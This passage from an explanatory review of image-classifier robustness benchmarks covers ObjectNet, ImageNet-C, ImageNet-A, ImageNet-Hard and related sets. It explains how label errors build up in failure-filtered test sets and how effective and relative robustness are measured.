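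ImageNetV2 is still useful for comparing models, since all of them are tested on the same pictures. The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shows that classifiers do worse on pictures that fewer people accept as examples of the class, and a user's own photographs may be like that. But the drop is poor evidence that classifiers would lose 12 points on a faithful repeat of the original test.

### Photographing objects under controlled conditions

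People tend to photograph objects in typical places and from flattering angles, so even a perfect repeat of ImageNet would have the same biases. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues addressed this in *ObjectNet* with controls, which experimental scientists use to stop subjects from succeeding through irrelevant cues. The team randomized the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint so that none of these would reveal the object's class. Mechanical Turk workers took the pictures with a phone app.

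ObjectNet contains common indoor objects and none of ImageNet's many animals, because workers needed to have each object at home and be able to move it. Its licence forbids fine-tuning models on the pictures, so that the set is used only for testing.

*ObjectNet* reported that the best models of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower on its test set than on other benchmarks. This drop was much larger than the one on ImageNetV2 and seemed to show that classifiers depended heavily on familiar backgrounds and poses.

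Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that ObjectNet pictures also often show several objects in a cluttered room, with only one of them as the label, whereas an ImageNet photograph often shows one object close up. If a picture of a teapot on a table is labelled "teapot", a classifier that answers "table" is marked wrong. Top-5 accuracy helps somewhat, but all five answers could still be other things in the room. The classifier therefore also has to locate the intended object, which ImageNet classifiers never learned to do.

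Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures from the 113 shared classes and ran the classifiers on the boxes alone. Accuracy was 10 to 15 percentage points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for the whole pictures. When Borji ran both versions through his own code, the gain was 20 to 30 points, because his code gave lower scores on whole pictures. This was possibly because he didn't average predictions over several altered copies of each picture. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70% with the boxes. Safety pins were the easiest class for most models even without boxes, probably because the pictures tended to show a single pin in someone's hand.

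Subtracting the more cautious gain from the published drop leaves roughly 25 to 35 points. Borji also considered adding 25 points to Barbu and colleagues' best results, but that still did not close the gap to ImageNet. The boxes may slightly overstate the classifiers' accuracy, since in real use the object's location is not provided.

Backgrounds and viewpoints may not explain all of the remaining gap. Borji looked through the pictures and judged many of them hard for people as well, and those that were easy for models tended to be easy for people. He calls this part of his analysis qualitative and somewhat anecdotal, so it doesn't provide an estimate of the best achievable score. The drop on ObjectNet is real and large, but it reflects clutter and some hard-to-recognize pictures as well as odd poses.

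### Changing the style of the picture

ImageNet's annotators were told to reject drawings and paintings. A drawing of a banana is therefore unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on ImageNet, though people recognize it easily. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R both test classifiers on these excluded kinds of images.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch, a set of pictures in which colour and texture give little help, to test a training method. The method penalises a network for predicting the class from small patches, because earlier work had shown that image networks rely more on fine texture than on overall shape. They collected the pictures by searching the web for "sketch of" followed by the class name, limited the results to black and white, and cleaned them by hand. The set has about 50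 images per class, as in the ImageNet validation set.

Hendrycks and colleagues searched more widely for ImageNet-R. They combined class names with words for styles such as "cartoon" or "origami", searched mostly on Flickr, and had annotators pick out the pictures that showed the class. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes ImageNet-R as emphasising shape over texture, like ImageNet-Sketch. But unlike sketches, plush toys and oil paintings usually keep some of the object's colour, and toys are also solid objects photographed with real light and shadow.

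The two sets also differ in how hard their classes are to tell apart. ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including 120 dog breeds, some of which differ mainly in coat or colour. A black-and-white drawing may not hold enough information to distinguish two such breeds, so some mistakes may reflect the drawing rather than the model. ImageNet-R's narrower choice of classes avoids much of this problem, so ambiguous pictures are unlikely to explain ResNet-50's 56-point drop in accuracy on that set.

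A single ImageNet-R score covers many styles, and a model might do well on paintings but badly on embroidery. Neither set pairs its images with photographs of the same objects. The artist may have changed the texture and pose and left out the background, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused the errors. The styles may also not be new to models trained on web images, which probably include many drawings.

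### Damaging the validation images

Altering existing images avoids several of these problems. Each altered image keeps the original's label and can be compared with the original, so any change in the model's answer must come from the alteration.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C this way. They chose 15 corruptions in four groups:

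- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changed brightness.
- **Digital:** changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

A program applies each corruption to every validation image at five levels of severity, from barely visible to nearly unrecognisable. This gives 75 altered copies of each image. Where possible, the program also varies the corruption within a level, so no two images get the same fog. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" image also has slight compression damage.

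Some corruptions are much more harmful than others, and a plain average would give the most weight to the worst ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet. For corruption c, let E₁ to E₅ be the model's top-1 error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ AlexNet's. The corruption error is

CE(c) = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅)

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage:

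mCE = 100 × [CE(1) + … + CE(15)] / 15

Lower scores are better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, with individual corruption errors ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur, where it is hardly better than AlexNet.

A more accurate classifier will usually have a lower mCE even if it is no better at handling corruption, because it starts with fewer errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score, the relative mCE, which subtracts each model's error on clean images before dividing. Suppose AlexNet's error under some corruption averages 80% and ResNet-50's averages 62%. The corruption error is 62/80, or 78%. Their errors on clean images are 43.5% and 23.9%, so the corruption has added 36.5 points for AlexNet and 38.1 for ResNet-50. The relative score is 38.1/36.5, or 104%, which means that corruption raises ResNet-50's error slightly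 more than AlexNet's, although ResNet-50 still makes fewer errors overall.

The measured scores follow this pattern for ResNet-50, though not for some other networks of the period.

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
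| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness to corruption had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet after adjusting for accuracy on clean images. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so clean accuracy can't explain its advantage.

ImageNet-C figures from different papers are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different versions of the procedure. It reports both a plain average error and the mCE, which are different measures, so a plain error of 60% is not equivalent to an mCE of 60. Other papers report accuracy, as Huang and colleagues did in their comparison of adaptation methods.

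The corruptions also only imitate the effects of cameras and weather, and Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes weakly predicts robustness to natural ones.

### When training resembles the test

Anyone can run the ImageNet-C program on training images and teach a network to handle those 15 corruptions. The network's score would then greatly overstate how well it handles corruption in general. Earlier experiments had shown that training on one kind of blur does not prepare a network for other kinds. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to say so clearly if they did. They allowed training with other distortions and supplied four extra corruptions, including speckle noise and lens spatter, for tuning.

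Many methods for improving robustness use data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of the images. A method can follow this rule by avoiding all 15 corruptions and still produce copies that look much like them. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed this in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They trained networks with several kinds of augmentation and tested them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations included. Networks trained with geometric changes, such as shifting the picture, did much better than a network without them, while colour changes gave no gain. The training procedure laid altered copies over one another, and overlaid copies that are slightly shifted look like a blur.

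To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues ran altered pictures through a separate network trained with only default augmentation. They recorded how far each alteration t moved the network's internal features, on average over a sample of pictures. Call this list of numbers f(t). The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

distance = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − f̄‖ over many sampled augmentations a

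where f̄ is the average of f over random versions of the corruption. They call this the minimal sample distance. It uses the closest augmentation rather than the average one because a network needs very few relevant examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the mixture was almost zero.

They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between error and the augmentations' distance from the corruption was above 0.6, so networks usually handled a corruption better when their training augmentations were closer to it. Brightness was an exception. Published methods followed the same trend. Patch Gaussian, for instance, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, was close to the noise corruptions in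 the test. Together with the blur experiment, the correlations make a fairly strong case that resemblance caused the gains, though they don't prove it.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar"), from new corruptions that are dissimilar to the original 15 by their measure. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did markedly worse on it than on the original. Some still beat the ordinary baseline, and the amount of benefit that carried over varied by method.

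This is a severe test, because Mintun and colleagues chose the new corruptions to be unlike the old ones. The damage real cameras produce may well be closer to ImageNet-C, in which case the methods would help more than they do on C̄. But an improved mCE from augmentation does not by itself establish general robustness to corruption. A researcher who claims general robustness should also test on corruptions that look unlike anything in the training procedure.

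## Test sets made by keeping the images a model gets wrong

One way to get a hard test set is to run a classifier on a large pool of images and keep only the ones it gets wrong. Many papers call this adversarial filtering. For ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-C, researchers instead decided what kind of image they wanted and measured accuracy afterwards.

Good classifiers name most new photographs correctly, so a random sample would reveal little about their weaknesses. Screening out the images a model gets right removes the easy ones with little effort, including those it gets right only through a spurious correlation. But the remaining images depend on which model did the screening, and they can include mislabeled images that the model named correctly.

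### How Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues were, by their own account, the first to collect an image dataset with a failure screen. Makers of text datasets had already used screens, mostly to remove the easiest examples. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest images, in six steps:

1. They downloaded images of 200 ImageNet classes from sites including Flickr and iNaturalist, where users post and identify wildlife photographs. The users' own tags gave each image a provisional label.
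2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on every image. One was an ImageNet network with further training on the 200 classes. The other was an ordinary ImageNet network that could answer only with those 200.
3. Each network classified ten crops of the image. If either network got any crop right, they deleted the image.
4. They also deleted the image if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
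5. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were far more common than others, so they let each confusion appear at most 15 times in the shortlist.
6. Graduate students picked the final images from the shortlist by hand. They looked for clear pictures with a valid label that showed only one of the classes.

The search for dragonfly images started with 81,413 from iNaturalist. Keeping only those the two networks got wrong left 8,925, and the cap on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The students picked 80, and could have picked hundreds more with more time. Many web photographs show objects from more than one class, so the students memorised the list of classes before making their selections. The selection work took several months. The finished dataset has 7,500 images.

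A correct prediction on any of twenty crops was enough to remove an image, and the 15% limit removed many that the networks only narrowly misclassified. ImageNet's own test images could not have supplied such a dataset, because this screen would have removed every image in some classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how much ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet, using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two collections of images by the features an image network computes from them. The distance is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test images, and about 50 between ImageNet-A and the validation images. This doesn't show how much of the large difference comes from the screen and how much from the websites, since ImageNet-A differs from ImageNet in both.

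### Screens with zoomed crops and generated images

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard (2023) with a different model and many more crops. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) describes the procedure. The candidate images came from seven datasets with ImageNet's classes, including ImageNet itself, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. The CLIP model ViT-L/14 classified 324 crops of each image, at 36 zoom scales and nine positions per scale. The team kept an image only if CLIP misclassified all 324 crops.

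A classifier may miss a small bird in a photograph of a garden but name it easily once zooming makes the bird fill the frame. Taesiri and colleagues wanted images that stay hard even after zooming. They also removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, and estimated that about 14.7% of the remaining labels were faulty. The dataset has 10,980 images, a little over half from ImageNet.

For ImageNet-D, released in 2024, Zhang and colleagues generated pictures with a diffusion model, a program that makes images from written descriptions, and kept the ones that four models misclassified. A generator can supply as many candidates as the builder wants, but it may draw something other than what the description asked for. A classifier that correctly recognises what is in such a picture will then be marked wrong.

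Test-set builders have since applied the same idea to models that answer questions about images. OODBench uses two image-text models to screen its images. Guo lists another example, ZeroBench (2025), whose makers required every current model to fail.

### A test that is hardest for the screening model

When a test set keeps only the images a model gets wrong, that model scores close to zero on it by construction. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) measured 0.00% accuracy for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17%. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% of normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes right, but none of this drop is a discovery about ResNet-50, because the images were chosen because ResNet-50 got them wrong.

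The informative result is how other models do. The ImageNet accuracies below come from Guo's measurements and the ImageNet-A accuracies from Hendrycks and colleagues.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 1.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 1.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 2.2% |

Only ResNet-50 was used to select the images, and the other networks do just as badly on them. Hendrycks and colleagues reasonably concluded that these networks share weaknesses. But the table also shows that ImageNet-A cannot be used to rank them. ResNet-34 is almost 17 points more accurate than AlexNet on ImageNet and about equally accurate on ImageNet-A, where random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%.

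Taori and colleagues found the same pattern across a much larger collection of models. When they plotted ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy on the matching classes, the trend bent sharply at about the level of ResNet-50. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on ImageNet-A. Among stronger models, each additional percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, whose images were not selected using a model's mistakes, the corresponding gain is only about one point.

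The position of the bend suggests that the filtering caused it. Weaker models also fail on the images that ResNet-50 gets wrong in every crop, while a slightly better model can get many of them right. A jump from 5% to 30% on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect a few points of ordinary improvement, without any special progress on unusual images.

Hendrycks and colleagues also used ImageNet-A to compare ways of making models more robust, and the choice of screening model could affect this comparison. They tested several kinds of data augmentation on ResNet-50. Training on pictures with the textures of paintings added 0.13 points, and the best method, which pastes parts of one image into another, reached 7.3%. Changing the architecture helped more, with 22.4% for a redesigned 152-layer network and 28.2% for a transformer called DeiT-base. They concluded that better architectures were the more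 promising route. However, every augmented network was a ResNet-50, the design whose errors were used to select the images, while the new architectures were both stronger and less similar to it. The low scores of DenseNet and AlexNet suggest that similarity to the screening model alone explains little of the difference, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of a stronger architecture.

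The unfairness is clearer in rankings. Guo ran 103 classifiers on samples of both datasets. ResNet-50 came last on ImageNet-A, and CLIP ViT-L/14 came last on ImageNet-Hard. That CLIP model gets 75.5% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, yet AlexNet, which gets 56.5%, beat it on ImageNet-Hard. This result is not a good reason to choose AlexNet over CLIP for difficult photographs. If Taesiri and colleagues had screened ImageNet-Hard with another model, that model would probably have come last.

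Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the problem in language datasets, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They found that the ranking of the tested models could depend on which model was used to select the examples. A common filtering method also kept an unusually large share of examples on which human annotators disagreed.

### Background and framing in ImageNet-A

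After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of mistake. Networks tended to mistake any thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders), or to rely on colour and texture. Across a series of pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed from cliff to lynx to fox squirrel. These are impressions from browsing, and the researchers give no count of how often each mistake occurs.

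Li and colleagues examined one explanation more closely. They noticed that in ImageNet-A the object often takes up little of the picture, and the background is cluttered or unusual, such as a beach behind a stingray. They made heat maps for 100 random images, showing which regions most influenced a ResNeXt-50 network's answer. The network got 6 right, and in about 70% of its mistakes the highlighted region did not overlap the object at all. This evidence is only suggestive, because they judged the overlap by eye and heat maps are a rough guide to what a network uses.

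They then tested the idea with object detectors, taking the class of the detector's most confident box as the answer for the whole image. They also retrained the classifiers at a larger image size, because the detectors used larger images than the classifiers normally do.

| Network | Classifier, usual size | Classifier, larger image | Inside a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 3.9% | 10.2% |
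| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 7.4% | 22.3% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 15.3% | 22.2% |

Locating the object helped every network more than the larger image did. But the detectors had another advantage, because Li and colleagues trained them further on the 200 ImageNet-A classes, using pictures with boxes drawn around the objects. They mostly avoided this problem in a test with EfficientNet-B7, a classifier they left unchanged and applied to the 20 boxes that a separate detector ranked most likely to contain an object. Its accuracy rose from 38.1% to 45.7%, a smaller gain but better evidence that framing affects accuracy.

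The model still misclassified more than half of the images. Li and colleagues also cropped the objects by hand to make a version called ImageNet-A-Plus, and classifiers were still far less accurate than people on this version. Framing therefore explains some of the failures on ImageNet-A, as it does on ObjectNet, and unusual poses, lighting or partly hidden objects may explain others.

The rule used to select images affects which of these difficulties end up in the test set. Guo applied a version of ImageNet-A's rule to ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the correctly labelled images that the rule kept, the labelled object filled a median of 21% of the picture, compared with 44% for all images of the same classes. ImageNet-Hard's rule kept almost no images with small objects, because at least one zoomed crop nearly always gave CLIP a better view. A model that improves at finding small objects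 should therefore gain more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-Hard.

### Why a screen keeps wrong labels

A label error is an incorrect scoring label for an image. If a photograph of a suspension bridge has the label "pier", a classifier that answers "suspension bridge" counts as wrong. The image can pass a screen for model failures because the models recognised it correctly, and using better models won't remove it.

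Measuring how often this happens requires more reliable labels for a whole pool of images. The ImageNet validation set has two such sets of labels. In *Are We Done with ImageNet?*, Beyer and colleagues (2020) made one set, the ReaL labels, by having people accept or reject classes that a group of models had proposed for each image. The method's weakness is that people could not add a class that no model had suggested.

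For ReImageNet, published in August 2026, Volkov and colleagues relabelled ImageNet images from scratch. They trained seven annotators, who worked through groups of related classes, such as terriers or snakes. Before labelling a group, annotators studied its images and wrote working definitions, because ImageNet's class names often don't match the pictures. They then drew a box around every object that belonged to an ImageNet class and that a person would notice on first viewing. They could see suggestions from models but didn't have to follow them. They traced one photograph, labelled as a Saharan horned viper, to a wildlife biologist in Utah and changed the label to sidewinder, an American snake that looks nearly identical.

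By this count, about a third of the validation images show objects from several ImageNet classes, and 3.8% show none. Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models with the new labels, counting an answer as correct if it matched any class found in the image. Five of the ten appear below.

| Model | Original labels | ReImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version tested) | 86.7% | 89.0% |
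| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |

Part of each gain comes from the more lenient scoring, since an image with four correct answers is easier to get right than one with a single answer. But the scoring was equally lenient for every model, yet GPT-5.4 gained five points and EVA-02 almost nothing. EVA-02 is a supervised ImageNet model, so it has probably learned some of the dataset's labelling patterns, including the mistakes. The correction is large enough to move SigLIP 2 from just behind EfficientNetV2 to just ahead of it.

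### Counting the errors among survivors

Guo used both relabellings to count the wrong labels among the images that failure screens keep. The study tested hundreds of combinations of 103 public classifiers as screens: 67 networks trained with ImageNet labels, 22 zero-shot image-text models, and 14 models with large-scale pretraining and a final stage that uses ImageNet's labels. Excluding images that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

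| Screen, applied to ImageNet validation images | Share that survives | Wrong labels among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 11.1% |
| one ResNet-50 fails | 23.5% | 27.6% |
| at least 50 of 66 supervised classifiers fail | 11.5% | 42% |
| ImageNet-D's rule: four models fail | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| all 66 supervised classifiers fail | 3.8% | 61% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule: CLIP fails on 324 crops | 3.3% | 53.6% |

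All 66 supervised classifiers get the same 1,892 images wrong. Most of these images have the wrong label. Another 26% have a correct label but show objects from several classes, so a model may have named a different object in the image. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single class in which no model names anything that is present.

The link between a screen's strictness and its error rate follows from counting. Take N images, of which a share π have wrong labels. Let c be the share of the wrongly labelled images that survive, and f the share of all images that survive. There are then πN wrongly labelled images, cπN of them survive, and the total number of survivors is fN. The share of wrong labels among survivors is

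θ = cπN / (fN) = πc/f

Wrong labels become more common whenever c is larger than f, meaning that wrongly labelled images survive more often than images in general. For the screen of 66 classifiers, π is 11.1%, f is 3.8% and θ is 61%, which gives

c = θf/π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

About 21% of the wrongly labelled images survive. The same calculation for the correctly labelled ones gives

(1 − θ)f / (1 − π) = 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889 ≈ 0.017

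or about 1.7%. A wrong label makes an image roughly 12 times as likely to get through. Even so, 79% of wrongly labelled images don't survive, because at least one of the 66 networks gives the wrong label as its answer. The networks may have learned such mistakes from the training labels, or the wrong class may look much like the right one.

Guo found that c depends on f in a regular way. When a screen becomes stricter by requiring more models to fail, the fitted relation is roughly

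c = 1.48 × f^0.58

Putting this into the formula for θ shows that the share of wrong labels grows by a factor of 2^0.42, about 1.34, each time the number of survivors halves. For ImageNet-D's rule, where f is 10.8%, the relation predicts a θ of about 42%, and the measured value was 41.4%. Guo fitted the relation only to supervised networks, and it predicted θ for the screens built from the two other groups of models with an average error of 2.4 percentage points.

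That is good evidence that the pattern holds for new models, but those tests used the same ImageNet photographs. On ImageNetV2, the relation predicted that 46% of the images all 66 classifiers miss would be mislabelled, but the figure was 67% according to another team's relabelling of the set. Someone building a test set could use the relation as a warning, but would need to check a sample of the surviving images to estimate the actual error rate.

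Zooming weakens the effect but does not remove it. Guo tried the 324 crops on each image that ResNet-50 got wrong in the usual central crop. At least one crop gave the labelled answer for 90% of the correctly labelled images and 78% of the wrongly labelled ones. With so many attempts, a network will often give the label by luck or because a crop frames a similar-looking object. A correct answer on one of the crops is therefore weak evidence that the network recognised the object.

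Strict screens work much like tools for finding label errors. A common tool flags images for which models give the label a low probability. Guo ranked the validation images this way and took the same number as survive the screen of 66 classifiers. Of the images taken, 58% had wrong labels and 77% also survived the screen. Builders of failure-screened benchmarks thus keep as test questions the kind of images that people cleaning a dataset recheck or discard.

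These percentages are only as reliable as the relabellings, which differ on whether the original label is right for 14% of the images. Of the 5,410 original labels that are wrong according to ReImageNet, only 3,008 are also wrong according to ReaL. Annotators are also most likely to make mistakes on hard images. Still, the share of wrong labels is higher among hard images under either relabelling. Under ReaL, it rises from 15.7% overall to 69% among images that all 66 classifiers miss.

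The study is also a single-author preprint. Guo promised to release the code and data later, so readers could not rerun the analysis when the preprint appeared.

### Why ImageNet-A has fewer errors than its screen suggests

The released ImageNet-A is an exception. One volunteer labelled 200 of its images for Guo without seeing any model's answers. The volunteer could decide on 140 of them and found that 10% of those had wrong labels, with a margin from 5% to 16%. In ImageNet, 11.1% of labels are wrong overall and 6.5% are wrong in the same 200 classes, which is the fairer comparison.

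The restricted list of answers explains part of this result. Guo applied ImageNet-A's selection rule to the 10,000 validation images from ImageNet-A's 200 classes, using one of the two ResNet-50s. When the network could answer with any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those had wrong labels. When it could answer only with the 200, the rule kept 2.3%, but 24% of those still had wrong labels.

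When the network chooses from a shorter list of answers, some of its mistakes become correct answers, and the screen no longer keeps those images. A wrongly labelled image can also drop out, if its true class is not on the list and the network's next best match is the wrong label. Correctly and wrongly labelled images seem to drop out at about the same rate, so the screen keeps fewer images but the share with wrong labels does not rise. A prediction based on f alone put that share at 60% for this screen, which was far too high.

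But 24% is still well above 6.5%, so restricted answers alone can't account for the low error rate of the finished dataset. The students' selection probably explains most of the remaining gap. They kept only 80 of 1,452 shortlisted dragonfly pictures, looking for ones with a clear, valid label. The original screen also used a second network and different websites, which Guo's replay doesn't reproduce.

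Volkov and colleagues give some reason to doubt that ImageNet-A is this clean. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer and treated a label as likely wrong if it differed from that answer. The rate of such labels was 14.8% for ImageNet-A and 2.6% for ImageNet images of the same classes. From the difference, they estimated that at least 433 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 labels, or 5.8%, are wrong.

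Their method assumes that two models agree on a wrong answer equally often in both datasets. This assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, because its makers chose pictures that mislead networks, and two networks can be misled in the same way. But Guo's evidence is weak too. The volunteer called 60 of the 200 images unclear, so the share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how one counts those images. On 30 test images with known labels, the volunteer never rejected a correct label but missed 4 of 14 wrong ones. The data are compatible with an error rate no higher than that of the same ImageNet classes, but also with one twice as high.

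Even if only about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, a model that always named the right object would score about 90%. The highest score in Guo's sample was 91.5%, so differences between the best current models' scores may depend more on label errors than on how well the models recognize objects.

### Corrected labels on ImageNet-Hard

ImageNet-Hard has a much higher label error rate than ImageNet-A. Guo matched 5,646 of its images to their originals in the ImageNet validation set, so they could be checked against ReImageNet without new labelling. For 32% of the 5,464 images with a clear annotation, ImageNet-Hard's accepted answers include no correct label. That is more than twice the 14.7% that Taesiri and colleagues estimated for the whole dataset, but they didn't describe their method, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

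The evidence for images from other sources also comes from one volunteer, who judged 41% of 143 sketches, ObjectNet photographs and other pictures to be wrongly labelled. The figure for the ObjectNet photographs was 66%, which is hard to believe because the people who took them knew which object they were photographing. The volunteer may often have been unable to recognise the object. The 32% figure for the ImageNet images is more reliable.

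How much these errors lower a good model's accuracy depends on how the answers are scored. If the corrected answers count as well as the original ones, the best model's accuracy on the ImageNet part rises from 62.5% to 70.5%. This scoring is generous, because an answer that matches a wrong original label still earns credit. Guo therefore also scored the models against only the classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the image, leaving out images with no ImageNet class. On these images, the same model's accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be chance.

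The change is small because two larger changes nearly cancel out. The model gained about 9 points because 26% of its original errors were now marked correct, and lost about 8 because 13% of its original correct answers were now marked wrong. The answers now marked wrong had matched a label for something that isn't in the picture.

Rankings changed little. Guo compared them using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that change it. With the stricter scoring, τ was 0.93, so about 96% of pairs kept their order, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. It is therefore fairly safe to compare models that are far apart on ImageNet-Hard, but a model's accuracy there is a poor estimate of how often it recognises hard images. Estimates of effective robustness are more sensitive to the correction.

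Under the more generous scoring of the ImageNet images, CLIP ViT-L/14 rose only from 103rd to 101st of 103 models. Correcting the labels doesn't remove the advantage that other models have over the model whose errors were used to select the images.

### Screening first and checking labels afterwards

Checking can remove most of the label problem. For example, AdVQA contains questions about images, written by people trying to fool a model. Two other annotators judged whether each question could be answered from the image, with a third to break ties, and only questions that at least two considered answerable were kept. Guo compared AdVQA with VQA v2, an unscreened set. Both have ten human answers per question. Fewer than five of the ten annotators agreed on any answer for 10.5% of questions in AdVQA, compared with 19.2% in VQA v2. Guo had expected more disagreement in AdVQA. The two sets use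 different pictures and question writers, so the checking may not account for the whole difference.

Guo then tried the combination on ImageNet. Guo started with the 5,735 validation images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers get wrong, and kept the 444 for which both relabellings confirm the original label and no other class. The 36 classifiers not used in the screening averaged 22% accuracy on the 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, compared with 79% on the whole validation set. About half of their apparent errors were due to wrong labels, but the 444 images were still much harder than ordinary ones.

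With a stricter screen, which keeps only the images that all 66 classifiers miss, just 41 of 1,892 images passed the check. The check is severe, since both relabellings must agree on a single class, and it probably threw out some good images. Even so, 41 images are too few to compare models. Builders who want a large set of checked images therefore need a much larger starting pool or a milder screen. They also need people to label the images that pass the screen, because newly downloaded photographs have no existing labels like ReImageNet's.

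## Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

A classifier that gets more shifted images right than an older one may just be more accurate in general. The networks that Recht and colleagues tested on ImageNetV2 kept almost the same ranking as on the original images, so ordinary progress on ImageNet raised both scores. If a new training method adds three points on a shifted test set, the gain could come from robustness or from better accuracy overall. Taori and colleagues found that papers on robustness typically reported such gains without separating the two.

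### Effective and relative robustness

The remedy is to compare each model with ordinary models of the same ID accuracy. Taori and colleagues call a model standard if its developers trained it only on the usual ImageNet training set and did not aim at robustness. They plot the standard models' shifted accuracy against their ID accuracy and fit a baseline β, where β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from a standard model with ID accuracy x:

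logit β(x) = a × logit(x) + b, with logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)]

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. On this scale, a rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% is as large as one from 50% to 68%. The scale also keeps every predicted accuracy between 0% and 100%, whereas the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted to ImageNetV2 predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below about 18% on the original ImageNet test set.

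With acc₁ for a model's ID accuracy and acc₂ for its shifted accuracy, effective robustness is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

A standard model has a ρ of about zero. For example, suppose a = 1 and b = −0.5. The shift then multiplies a standard model's odds of being right by e^−0.5, or about 0.61. At 80% ID accuracy, the odds fall from 4 to 2.43, which lowers accuracy to 70.8%. At 90%, they fall from 9 to 5.46, which lowers accuracy to 84.5%.

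| | ID accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline β | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 80% | 74% | 70.8% | +3.2 points |
| Model D | 90% | 83% | 84.5% | −1.5 points |

Model D gets more images right than model C on both test sets. Compared with ordinary models of similar accuracy, however, D does slightly worse under the shift, while C does clearly better. The raw drops barely reflect this difference, at 6 points for C and 7 for D. ImageNet-C's relative mCE has a similar weakness, because it compares a model's raw drop with AlexNet's without accounting for how ordinary models' drops change with accuracy.

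A high ρ does not make a model worth using. If some training method turned model D into model C, ρ would rise by 4.7 points while the model got worse on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when an intervention turns model f into model f′:

τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

Here τ is 74 − 83, or −9 points. Positive relative robustness isn't enough either, since a larger network with ordinary training can have a positive τ and a ρ of zero. A useful robustness intervention needs both to be positive.

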